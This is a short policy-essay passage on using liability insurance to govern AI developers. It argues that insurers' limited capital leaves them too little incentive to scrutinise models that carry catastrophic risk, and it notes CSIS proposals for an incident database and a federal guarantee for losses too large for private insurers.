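AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of hiring certifiers. An insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the AI insurer AIUC also audits its clients and says it plans financial incentives that would avoid the agencies' race to the bottom.

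This could work well for ordinary losses, such as a chatbot giving customers costly wrong answers, once there are enough claims to set prices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack the necessary data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It recommends a national database of incidents.

But suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer with $2 billion of capital can't lose more than $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 million. It could charge many times that amount and still have far too little reason to insist on safety. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal guarantee for AI losses too large for private insurers. That would help compensate victims, but the insurer would still have only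 its own $2 billion at stake when deciding how carefully to examine the model.
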